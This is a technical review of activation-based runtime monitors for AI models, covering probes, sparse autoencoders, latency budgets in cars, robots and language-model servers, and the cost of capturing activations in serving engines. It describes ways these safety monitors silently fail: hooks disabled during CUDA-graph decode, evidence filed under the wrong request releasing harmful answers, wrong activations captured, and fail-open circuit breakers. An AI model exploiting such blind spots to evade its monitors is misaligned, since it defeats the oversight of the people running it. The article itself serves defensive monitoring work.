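# Monitoring a Model's Internal States under Real-Time and Embedded Hardware Limits

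## What these monitors read and what a deadline demands of them

Internal-state monitoring checks what an AI model is doing by examining the intermediate numbers it computes, not only its answer. A small program runs alongside the model, takes some of those numbers as input, and raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers that accompany a failure, an attack or an input unlike the training data. Researchers have built such monitors for car camera systems, robots and chatbots. In a car or on a robot, the computer is small, and the alarm has to come in time for the car to brake or the robot to release its grip. A chatbot server is a larger computer, but it is shared by many users who are waiting for responses.

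One reason to look inside a model is that a running system cannot check its outputs against the correct answers. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a car's software therefore has to find errors by indirect signs while driving. The model's own confidence is a poor sign. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and showed one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labelled about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability of 0.95 or more.

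### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation, and each entry belongs to one neuron. Training fixes the weights, but the network computes new activations for every input, so they carry information about that input.

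Language models and most recent robot policies are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of text, or patches of an image) and computes an activation for each token at each layer. Its layers do not overwrite what came before but add to it. If z_i is a token's activation on entering layer i, and f_i is what the layer computes, then

z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i).

Monitors usually read the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, because one point in it gives access to the combined output of all earlier layers.

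### From an activation to a verdict

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the activation x by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and compares the result with a threshold:

score = w·x + b; raise an alarm if score > τ.

A linear probe takes 2,000 multiplications to score an activation with 2,000 entries. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train probes on activations from a middle layer of Google's language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their most basic probe scores every token in the prompt and averages the results.

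A probe can help detect failures without being trained on examples of them. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It fits the probe only to successful demonstrations, to predict the fraction of the task remaining. While the robot works, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the schedule of an average successful run and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind.

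A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activation, before the monitor uses it, as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary, with only a few entries active at a time. Ideally each entry, or feature, corresponds to something a person can name. The monitor then tracks chosen features or feeds them to a small classifier. Unlike with a bare probe, an engineer can look up which feature set off the alarm. But with a dictionary of 32,000 features, this extra step takes 64 million multiplications for the same 2,000-entry activation if the encoder computes every feature.

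The remaining family needs no labels for good and bad. Engineers record the activations that the training data produce, and the monitor reports anything that does not fit the record. Cheng and colleagues describe several ways to define "fit":

- An on-off pattern notes which neurons in a layer are above zero. The monitor stores every pattern seen in training and flags a new one, or one that differs from every stored pattern in more than a set number of neurons. With a suitable data structure the check takes time proportional to the number of neurons.
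- A min-max box stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron, plus a small margin, and flags any value outside.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the training average, scaled by how much the training data vary in that direction.

The box takes little computation but checks each neuron separately. If two neurons normally rise and fall together, an input that drives one up and the other down can stay within both ranges and pass, while the Mahalanobis distance would expose it. A weakness of that distance is that the usual way of setting its threshold assumes activations follow a bell curve. Every monitor in this family detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors, so it can flag a strange scene that the network handles correctly and miss an ordinary one that the network misreads.

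### Deadlines, percentiles and throughput

"Fast enough" has at least three meanings. One is a hard real-time requirement, under which every result must arrive by its deadline and a correct result that arrives late counts as a failure. The relevant measure is the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long the code can take on given hardware.

Server operators usually set a percentile target instead, accepting some slow responses but limiting how slow the tail may be. MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind the MLPerf benchmarks, requires servers running the DeepSeek-R1 model to produce the first token within 2 seconds and later tokens at 80 ms each, both at the 99th percentile. The benchmark's interactive variant tightens these limits to 1.5 seconds and 15 ms. In *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a work-in-progress draft, Gaikwad (2026) calls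 for at least 1,000 samples for any reported 99th percentile.

A throughput target sets how much work a system must complete per second, regardless of how long any single request takes. In the offline scenario of MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* suite, the test program sends all queries at the start and measures only the total rate. Operators often combine throughput and latency targets. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) defines the goal of serving as maximizing goodput, the throughput that still meets the 99th-percentile latency limits.

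Timings from *FALCON* (2026), a camera-perception system for cars, show how far these standards differ. The system runs on an embedded FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular job. One test workload took a median of 95.5 ms per frame. Over 300,000 frames, the slowest took 169 ms, and 0.07 percent, or about 210, missed the deadline. That miss rate would easily meet a 99th-percentile target, but under a hard deadline each miss is a failure.

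### A car, a robot arm and a server

Vehicle cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 frames a second and lidar 10 to 20 sweeps, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) notes that perception software does not have to process every frame, because consecutive frames are similar. Cheng and colleagues consider 10 frames a second a realistic rate. That leaves 100 ms to process each frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

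Robots run on two clocks. Most VLAs produce output 3 to 10 times a second, while industrial robot controllers need input at 500 Hz or more, a mismatch that *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) describes. The common remedy is the action chunk: the model predicts a short sequence of movements in one run, and the robot carries out some or all of them before it switches to the next chunk. Longer stretches give smoother motion and slower reactions. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, put a number on this. If the robot executes H actions per chunk and the model takes L control steps to run, the average action rests on an observation that is

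(H − 1)/2 + L

steps old. With five actions of 50 ms each and a model that takes 100 ms, the average age is four steps, or 200 ms.

The effect of a delay depends on the task. In simulation, with the target moving at 0.1 metres a second, Wen and colleagues found that an imposed delay of 100 ms cut success from 71.5 to 40.5 percent on one task, but only from 86.5 to 74.0 percent on another. A monitor that holds back each chunk until it has checked it adds to L, as a slower model would, and there may be no spare time for the check. *CT-VAM* (2026), a compact robot policy, needs 200.6 ms per chunk on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots. The robot keeps moving for all but 0.6 ms of that time, so any further computation on the same path would make it pause.

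A language-model server reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives 50 to 100 ms per token as the usual target for interactive use. To keep the hardware busy, servers use continuous batching, which mixes tokens from many requests in each pass through the model and makes it harder for a monitor to read activations inside the serving engine. The time pressure differs from that in a car. A 200-token answer at 80 ms a token takes 16 seconds, so stopping it several tokens late is often acceptable, but a delay in the shared pass slows the response for every user in the batch.

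### The reaction budget

In all these settings, what counts is the time from the moment something starts to go wrong to the moment the system has done something about it. It is a sum:

T_react = T_evidence + T_capture + T_monitor + T_decide + T_act.

T_evidence is the wait until the activations contain a usable sign of trouble. T_capture is the time to get the activations from the model to the monitor, and T_monitor is the time to compute the score. T_decide is the time to turn scores into a decision, for instance with a rule that requires three suspicious frames in a row. It can also include a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes uncertain cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone settles cases that score very low or very high, and a language model classifies those in between, which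 are fewer than one in ten. T_act is the time to brake, halt the arm or cut off the answer.

An inline monitor runs on the model's critical path and can stop an output before it is released, so its capture, scoring and decision times add to the model's latency. An asynchronous monitor runs in parallel with the model and reports later, which avoids most of that delay but means some outputs take effect before the monitor has evaluated them.

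Publications on monitoring tend to quote T_monitor, which is the easiest term to measure and often the smallest. Two studies of driving models show how misleading a single term can be. On the small car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the median time from camera capture to motor signal was 59.5 ms, of which the neural network took 2.5 ms. Queueing before the network ran took 13 ms, and the wireless camera link took longer than that. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a driving model called DriveVA on a full-size vehicle's onboard computer against a 1.2-second deadline. Its median inference time met the deadline while the vehicle was parked, but on the road the median time from the exposure of the newest camera frame to the finished plan was 1.50 seconds.

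T_evidence can outweigh all the other delays. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed their probe at 0.026 ms on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. In simulated runs that failed, its alarm came on average 60 percent of the way through the episode. In a 20-second episode, that would be at second 12, even if the probe took 0.1 ms or no time at all. Part of the wait is not due to the probe, since the clock starts with the episode and some failures begin late. Still, with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode.

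### Measuring a monitor

The false alarm rate is the share of good cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of bad cases in which it does. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Detection delay is the time from the start of the problem to the alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues, among others, count from the start of the episode instead, which gives longer delays.

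A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without its unit. The 5 percent above refers to whole episodes. *TERMon* (2026), a hardware monitor prototyped for an FPGA, has a false alarm rate of 1.03 percent per inference, measured on 8,000 clean runs of an image classifier. Although lower, this rate would produce about 370 false alarms an hour at ten inferences a second.

AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The progress probe reaches 0.909 on whole simulated episodes. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute this from the highest score in each episode, so a high score in the last second counts as much as one in the first, and the figure doesn't measure delay.

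Finally, designers must decide what happens when the monitor is late or broken. A fail-open system lets the action proceed, and a fail-closed system blocks it. Blocking is simple on a server, which can withhold the next token. A moving machine needs a safe alternative action, because a car cannot just stop in the fast lane, and Wen and colleagues found that even pauses spoil robot tasks that depend on continuous motion. *FALCON* uses a watchdog, a timer that replaces every late result with an output marked as a fallback, so that the rest of the car's software does not rely on it.

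### Quantization

Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. In the common 8-bit integer format (INT8), software divides each number by a scale factor and rounds it to one of 256 levels; 4-bit integers (INT4) allow only 16. Embedded hardware needs quantization mainly because memory is limited. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A smaller model also runs faster, because each decode step has to read all the weights. At a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second, reading them takes 140 ms per token at 16 bits and 35 ms at 4 bits, before any other delay. Many embedded accelerators are also built around integer arithmetic. One component of the full perception model in *FALCON* took 6.7 seconds per frame in 32-bit arithmetic on the board's ordinary processor cores, and 505 ms after its developers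 converted it to run on the INT8 accelerator. The slow version was unoptimised, so fewer bits explain only part of the gain. The converted component gave the same answer as the original 97.3 percent of the time. Rounding also changes the activations that the monitor reads.

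## The argument that a probe costs almost nothing to run

A probe can add very little computation because it reads activations that the language model already computes to produce the next token. A separate text classifier has to process the same conversation from scratch. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the two for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2 percent of the model's size and added almost no computation.

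### Counting operations

If each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation, a linear probe on one layer of width d needs about 2d operations per token. An ordinary transformer with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, because nearly every parameter is a weight used in one multiplication and one addition.

This estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a token's activation draws on those of earlier tokens. Attention takes more computation as the conversation grows. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) adds a term of 2mdS operations per token for a model with m layers of width d and a conversation of S tokens. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers of width 8,192, 2N is 140 billion. At 4,000 tokens the attention term adds about 5 billion, less than 4 percent, and the paper drops it. A probe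 on one layer of this model needs 16,384 operations per token, one for every 8.5 million that the model performs.

A probe that reads all L layers of width d needs 2Ld operations per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that reading all layers detected jailbreaks better than reading a few. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculated about 377,000 operations per token, using 46 layers of width 4,096. A small separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, so they describe the probe's added computation as "effectively zero".

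Those are not the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, however. The architecture printed by Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, Google's own description of the model, has 62 layers of width 5,376, and McKenzie and colleagues use the same values. The corrected sum is

2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations per token.

That is 77 percent more than the published figure, but the conclusion still holds. Based on the parameter counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the probe uses about 1/81,000 as many operations as the model it monitors and 1/12,000 as many as the 4B classifier.

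The difference in memory may matter even more on a small computer. The all-layer probe has 333,312 weights, which take up 0.67 megabytes at 16 bits each. Gemma 3 4B takes up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits and 2.6 gigabytes at 4 bits. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found the same pattern in running systems, with peak GPU memory of 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes for a model with a probe attached and 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes for the same model behind a separate guard.

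### Probes against language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's response could have serious consequences. They compared these probes with language models used as monitors. They prompted some of the monitors to classify the conversation and fine-tuned others after replacing their output layers with classifiers. The compute per token depends on the monitor's size and is the same for prompted and fine-tuned monitors.

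| Monitor | Operations per token | Multiple of the attention probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean probe | 16,384 | 0.5 |
| Softmax probe | 16,384 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 32,768 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0 billion | 61,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.03 billion | 62,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 490,000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24.3 billion | 740,000 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.6 billion | 1.7 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 4.3 million |

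The language-model figures come from McKenzie and colleagues, but two of the probe figures are double the ones they published. They give 8,192 operations for the mean probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, and 16,384 for the attention probe, which uses one set of weights to score each token and another to decide how much that score should count. These probe figures count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, while their model figures count them as two. On the published figures, an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about a million times as much computation as the attention probe, which fits the paper's headline saving of six orders of magnitude. On a consistent count, it needs about half a million times as much.

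The probes did about as well by AUROC as the fine-tuned monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But with the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model monitor.

Other monitors can also reuse the model's work. The table's figure for Llama-3.3-70B includes processing the whole conversation a second time, because the monitoring prompt presents it in a different format. McKenzie and colleagues note that the prompt could keep the original format and put the question at the end. The model would then process only the question and its answer, reusing stored results for the rest. For a 4,000-token conversation and a 50-token question, that would cut the computation from about 560 trillion operations to 7 trillion. The attention probe would need 131 million for the same conversation, still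 about 50,000 times fewer.

### How long separate text classifiers take

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) argues for probes partly on the ground that separate guard models take between 4 and 1,430 ms per conversation turn. The range, whose upper end is doubtful, comes from *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which was written by employees of the guardrail vendor Highflame.

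Albrethsen and colleagues timed the guards on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Two small classifiers took 4 ms per turn, Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) took 43 ms, Qwen3Guard (8 billion) 64 ms and Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) 125 ms. Models and guardrails they could reach only through the cloud took 77 to 317 ms, including network delay. Only the paper's discussion section gives Granite Guardian's latency as 1,430 ms, which contradicts the 125 ms in the results. The results therefore support a range of 4 to 125 ms for guards running locally on an A100.

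Timings on a workstation GPU are similar. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 ms for guards of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090. Slower hardware can take much longer. Albrethsen and colleagues' own classifier took 19 ms on both the A100 and the T4, a much smaller GPU, but 474 ms on a machine without a GPU.

How much of this time a user notices depends on the arrangement. Khatri and colleagues assume that a prompt filter, the model and a response filter run one after the other, with network delay on top:

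L_guard = T_prompt filter + T_model + T_response filter + 2T_network.

For a probe they write

L_probe = max(T_model, T_probe),

on the reasoning that it runs at the same time as the model. Their own probe, a six-layer network on Llama-3.1-8B, took less than 1 ms, compared with 50 to 500 ms for generation, though they do not name the hardware. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards. The second formula holds only for an asynchronous monitor, since an inline probe's time adds to the model's. And a prompt filter can run alongside the model too, if there is spare hardware for it.

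*SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, found that most guards that screen the prompt first add negligible delay, and some reduce the total delay, probably because the model generates no answer to a blocked prompt. On a server, the extra hardware for a separate guard may therefore be a bigger drawback than the delay. A robot with a single accelerator has to run the guard and the model on the same processor, so their delays add up.

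Checking an answer while the model writes it takes more computation, because the text monitor has to run repeatedly. *TrajGuard* (2026) tested both kinds of check on Vicuna-7B, with answers of up to 128 tokens. Scoring the internal states added 0.8 ms per answer, while a language-model judge that read the text every 40 tokens added 750 ms. But the internal scores alone had a false alarm rate of 18.4 percent. The complete system, which calls the judge only when the scores look suspicious, reduced that rate to 1 percent and added 190 ms.

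In *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the first version of Anthropic's system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report an inference overhead of 23.7 percent for two text classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is an estimate of added monetary cost, not delay. They calculated it by multiplying the average token counts of 1,000 prompts and answers from production traffic by Anthropic's prices. The average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607, so about 97 percent of the text that the classifiers processed was prompt. The overhead would be different for a service with short prompts and long answers.

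According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the successor system adds about 1 percent to compute. It is a cascade in which a probe passes about one exchange in eighteen to a text classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that the text classifier uses nearly all the compute in such a cascade.

### From operations to milliseconds

A probe's operation count doesn't translate directly into running time, because the processor spends most of its time on things other than arithmetic when the task is this small. When the probe runs on a GPU, the CPU has to launch each step, which typically takes a few microseconds however little work the step contains. The GPU then has to fetch the weights and activations from memory. If the CPU needs to act on the score, it also has to wait for the GPU to finish and copy the result back.

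Measurements show how much this fixed overhead matters. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer at the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the model needs an external tool. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe has 663,552 inputs and needs 1.3 million operations. A GPU performing 100 trillion operations a second would finish the arithmetic in 13 nanoseconds. Extracting the activations and running the probe took a measured 0.69 ms, about 50,000 times as long. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe has 59,392 inputs, about one eleventh as many, but took 0.38 ms.

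The same effect occurs on machines without a GPU. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for probing models while they run, gives timings for GPT-2, a small language model, on a CPU. Computing the norm of a 768-entry activation vector took about 24 microseconds, and running a small neural network on it took about 160. The network needs roughly 250 times as many operations but took only about seven times as long.

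A fixed delay of half a millisecond hardly matters for a large model. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that a probe lengthened the time between tokens by less than 0.5 percent under realistic server load. The same delay takes up a larger share of a faster model's running time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* puts the overhead of its probe below 1 percent, but also gives 10 to 100 ms as the typical time to process a prompt. If Qwen3-1.7B takes 10 ms, the probe's 0.38 ms is almost 4 percent of that time, though the probe accounts for less than 0.004 percent of the operations for a single token. The driving network on the small car described earlier runs in 2.5 ms, so the same 0.38 ms would add 15 percent.

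The arithmetic also holds only for simple probes. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of width 2,048. A sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, like the one described earlier, needs about 131 million operations per token on one layer, or 6.6 percent of what the model needs. Running one on all 16 layers would roughly double the total computation. Each autoencoder also adds 131 megabytes of 16-bit weights to read from memory, which takes 1.3 ms at 100 gigabytes a second. *ADTGuard* (2026), a more elaborate monitor than a linear probe, adds about 2.3 ms per generated token on Qwen3-8B. That is 3 percent of an 80 ms token budget, but 15 percent of the 15 ms that MLPerf's interactive variant allows.

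Finally, the argument depends on the activations being available to the probe. McKenzie and colleagues explicitly assume in their estimates that obtaining the activations of Llama-3.3-70B takes no extra compute. The model does produce these activations, but the serving software normally discards them after use, so a monitor needs extra code, called a hook, to capture them. In the RTX 3090 tests, a probe that had to run the model itself took 26 ms. Sharing the model's existing run cut this to 4 ms for the hook and scoring together, which is still several times the 0.35 to 0.69 ms measured for the tool-use probes.

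## The argument that getting at the activations is the real cost

Engineers who build monitoring into serving software accept that a linear probe needs almost no arithmetic, but they object that the ordinary tools for fetching the activations it reads can slow the model down several times over. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *ORIGAMI*, measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on A100 data-centre GPUs. They added a fixed vector to the activations of one layer, a technique called steering, which takes less arithmetic than a linear probe. With two common research libraries, the average time between tokens rose by 154 percent (NNsight) and 443 percent (TransformerLens, which they ran only once). With OrigaMI, their own system, which works inside the serving engine, it rose by 1.2 percent.

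### Why activations are hard to reach in a serving engine

Most measurements of this overhead come from vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models. Several optimisations make vLLM fast, but each makes activations harder to read.

At each step of continuous batching, the engine stacks the tokens it is about to process, from different requests, into one table with a row for each token. A prompt may fill hundreds of rows over several steps, while a request in the decode phase fills one row per step. When a request finishes, a new one can take its place, so row 7 may belong to one user at this step and to another at the next. *Undercurrent*, the probing system mentioned earlier, uses the scheduler's records to work out at each step which rows belong to which request. If a request's rows start at row r and the model has already processed c of its tokens, row r + k holds the request's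 token c + k, counting from zero.

In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested a faulty version of their monitor, which gathers evidence over the course of an answer. They filed the evidence by row number instead of by request and stopped clearing it when a new request arrived. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions. The system released answers to 878 harmful benchmark requests that the correct version had refused, with no sign that anything was wrong. A stricter version of the monitor, which keeps a record of every check it should have made, refused the affected requests.

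CUDA graphs cause a different problem. They save the time the CPU would spend launching each GPU operation, or kernel, separately. As Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Foundry*, the engine records one complete pass as a CUDA graph, including the order of the kernels and the memory addresses they use, then replays it with a single launch. An ordinary hook is a Python function that runs on the CPU between kernels. No Python runs during a replay, so the hook does nothing. According to *CoRun* (2026), engines commonly use graphs for decode but launch kernels individually for prefill, because prompts vary too much in length. A hook can therefore work while the model processes the prompt and stop working once the model starts generating the answer.

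Some values never reach the GPU's main memory. To reduce memory traffic, engines fuse several operations into one kernel that keeps its intermediate results on the chip. FlashAttention, the best-known example, computes attention without storing the attention scores, which are the weights that each token gives to earlier tokens. Some detectors of jailbreaks and false statements need these scores as input. A hook placed between two fused operations forces them to run separately, which can alter the model's output slightly because the GPU rounds the value when writing it to memory. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, found that most capture points left the output of Qwen3-0.6B identical to the last bit. Capturing the query and key vectors inside the attention step changed the output in 16-bit arithmetic but not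 in 32-bit.

Finally, the CPU normally queues work for the GPU in advance. While it waits for the GPU to copy back an activation, it queues nothing new, so the GPU may run out of work.

### What the slow route costs

Yu and colleagues measured the slowdown from losing the graph separately from the wait for copying. They ran Qwen3-1.7B on a workstation with RTX 4090 GPUs, with 64 requests of 128 tokens each, and copied the layers' activations to the CPU in several ways. Their own system, DMI-Lib, records the capture as part of the graph, stores the activations in a GPU buffer and copies them to the CPU in the background.

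| Method | Added time, prefill | Added time, decode |
|---|---:|---:|
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| Option built into the Hugging Face library | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The built-in option leaves the model's optimised computation almost intact but makes it wait for each copy. In prefill, the activations of all 28 layers for 8,192 tokens come to about 940 megabytes, so the wait doubles the running time. A decode step produces only 64 new tokens and about 7 megabytes, so the wait matters much less. Without its GPU buffer, DMI-Lib falls back on Python functions and loses the benefit of the graph, which accounts for nearly all of its added time. For a monitor that follows an answer token by token, losing the graph therefore adds more time than waiting for the copies.

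The same study found a larger slowdown on an H100, a faster data-centre GPU. Yu and colleagues tested the first version of vLLM Hook, an IBM add-on for reading and changing activations in vLLM. At one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 ms with the add-on and 12 to 34 ms without it. But in this test every system had to copy every layer's activations to the CPU. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 262 kilobytes per token, compared with 8 kilobytes for a single layer and a few bytes for a finished score. The result therefore shows the delay from recording a model's internal states in full, which few monitors need to do.

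In a test closer to what a real monitor needs, Zhang and colleagues read one layer of Qwen3-4B on an H100 and checked the result against a set of rules. Reading the layer with a Python hook meant giving up CUDA graphs, and the server kept only 35 to 49 percent of its normal throughput. Evaluating the rules on the CPU also required switching off several other optimisations, which alone reduced throughput by 15 to 19 percent. When the rules used features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), tested on Gemma-3-4B, CPU evaluation left 17 percent of normal throughput with 128 requests running at once, because the GPU had to stop for every feature value. When they captured the activations inside the CUDA graph and evaluated the rules on the GPU, the server kept at least 96.4 percent of normal throughput with every monitor they tried.

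All these percentages are relative to a well-optimised server. A program that handles one request at a time and never used CUDA graphs has less speed to lose, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no measurable delay from capturing one layer in that situation. Many robot programs are closer to this case than to a busy server. None of the tests described here ran on an embedded computer, where the slowdown could be larger or smaller. On NVIDIA's Jetson modules, the CPU and GPU share memory, which reduces the overhead of copying, but the slower CPU takes longer to launch each kernel.

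### Making capture part of the graph

If the capture is a GPU operation, the engine can record it with everything else, and every replay repeats it. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of vLLM Hook, which works this way. The add-on reserves a fixed block of GPU memory for each layer it reads before the engine records its graphs. During each pass, the graph copies the activations into these blocks. Code around the pass then sorts the rows by request and empties the blocks. When graphs are off, the add-on can fall back on Python hooks. Ko and colleagues describe the overhead as small but publish no measurements. The delays that Yu and colleagues found apply only to the earlier version.

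vLLM also has its own function for exporting activations, which its developers built for a technique that uses a small draft model to speed up a large one. According to the documentation of IBM's *vLLM Hook*, it requires the server to load a draft model, which takes up GPU memory even if the operator only wants the activations.

OrigaMI compiles monitors and steering methods into the graph from a short description of which layers they read or change. Blum and colleagues tested nine of them one at a time on models with 8 to 123 billion parameters, using two A100s for most models and eight for the largest. Throughput fell by 1.84 percent on average. Seven of the nine change activations as well as reading them, often in many layers, so the average probably overstates how much a simple monitor would reduce throughput. A probe that reads one layer to detect false statements caused one of the smallest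 losses. Running six applications at once reduced throughput on Llama-3.1-8B from 7,435 to 6,815 tokens per second, or about 8 percent.

A comparison with EasySteer, a rival steering library, suggests that OrigaMI's advantage comes mostly from running inside the graph. EasySteer can run its simplest methods there too, and its overhead was then about the same as OrigaMI's. Methods that made EasySteer split the graph and run Python between the pieces raised the average time between tokens by up to 68 percent.

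Attention scores need a different solution, because there is no stored value to copy. Blum and colleagues wrote a variant of FlashAttention that exports the large scores and ignores the rest. The kernel works through the earlier tokens in blocks, and a token's final score is its share of a total that is complete only after the last block. Each share can only shrink as the total grows, so the kernel can keep every token whose share so far exceeds a threshold τ, and a second kernel removes those that have fallen below it by the end. The shares add up to one, so no more than 1/τ of them can exceed τ. With 16,000 tokens and a threshold of 0.01, the final list has at most 1.6 million entries for each attention head, while the full table would have 256 million.

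In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and prompts of about 16,000 tokens, exporting the scores this way increased the average time between tokens by 4.9 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for recomputing them separately. The method discards small scores, so it doesn't suit a monitor that looks for many of them.

Capture inside the graph has drawbacks that throughput figures don't measure. The recording fixes memory addresses and operations, so adding a monitor normally means restarting the server and recording again. Blum and colleagues timed this at 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B, during which the server cannot serve requests. OrigaMI lets an operator install monitors in advance and switch them on and off in microseconds, but someone still has to choose the capture points by hand for each new model architecture. The system of Zhang and colleagues supports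 only one version of vLLM and cannot spread a model over several GPUs. For an organisation that updates its engine every few weeks, maintaining this code could easily cost more than the 2 to 4 percent of lost throughput.

### Capturing the wrong numbers

A monitor can also read from the right request and layer and still get the wrong activation. For Llama-family models, vLLM postpones each layer's last addition to the residual stream so that it can fuse the addition with the next layer's first operation. Each layer therefore returns two sets of numbers, the output of its last component and the residual stream without that output. A probe normally reads the full residual stream, which is the sum of the two.

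A hook that takes only the first set gets numbers of the right size and format, so the probe still produces a score without an error. *Undercurrent* adds the two sets and stops with an error if a layer returns output in an unexpected form. Before each release, a GPU test compares its captures in vLLM with captures from the Hugging Face library on two tiny models and allows a relative difference of 0.001. Taking only the first set would give a difference of about 1. Version 0.1.0 passed on an L4, a small data-centre GPU. *VERS* (2026), which presents a method for steering reasoning models, describes the same arrangement in vLLM and makes the same correction.

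Zhang and colleagues guard against a related failure, in which the capture does not run and the monitor reads values left over from an earlier step. Each time the graph copies an activation, it also records the current step number. If that number is not the one expected, the server sends a fixed refusal instead of the answer. When they removed the capture from 384 test requests, the server sent the refusal every time. The step number shows that an activation is fresh, but not that it comes from the right place in the model, so the comparison with a second library is still necessary.

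### Waiting for the verdict

Once the monitor has the activation, the designer has to decide whether the model should wait for the result. For inline monitors, *Undercurrent* estimates the delay per decode step as

Δ ≈ Σ m_e (t_c + t_e),

where the sum runs over the inline monitors, m_e is the number of activations that monitor e reads in the step, t_c is the time to copy one activation to the CPU, and t_e is the time to score it. Eight small neural networks that each need 160 microseconds per activation add 1.28 ms per token.

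The eight networks' 1.28 ms was 2.7 percent of the 47 ms that GPT-2 needed for each token on a laptop CPU, the only hardware on which the library's overhead has been measured. The effect on total throughput was too small to detect. Every configuration came within 7 percent of the speed of the unmonitored model, which itself varied by 5 percent between runs. The author, who works for Wrynx, the company that publishes the library, makes no claim about overhead on GPUs, where it would probably be a much larger share of the time per token. In the H100 tests by Yu and colleagues, vLLM produced a token of Qwen3-4B every 4.5 ms under light load, and 1.28 ms is 28 percent of that. The library also scores each activation separately, so with 32 requests in the batch the same eight networks would need 41 ms per step. Because the library's hooks are Python functions, it works in vLLM only with CUDA graphs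 switched off.

A time limit keeps one slow probe from holding up the model indefinitely. The operator can set a limit for each inline probe and choose whether the system fails open or closed when the probe exceeds it. A probe that always ran late would still delay every token by the full limit, so the library includes a circuit breaker. After five failures in a row, the breaker returns the probe to the default mode and logs a warning. By the library's own description, the default mode waits for as long as the probe takes. The breaker therefore removes the time limit from a probe that has repeatedly exceeded it, which makes the breaker unsuitable for a system with a hard deadline.

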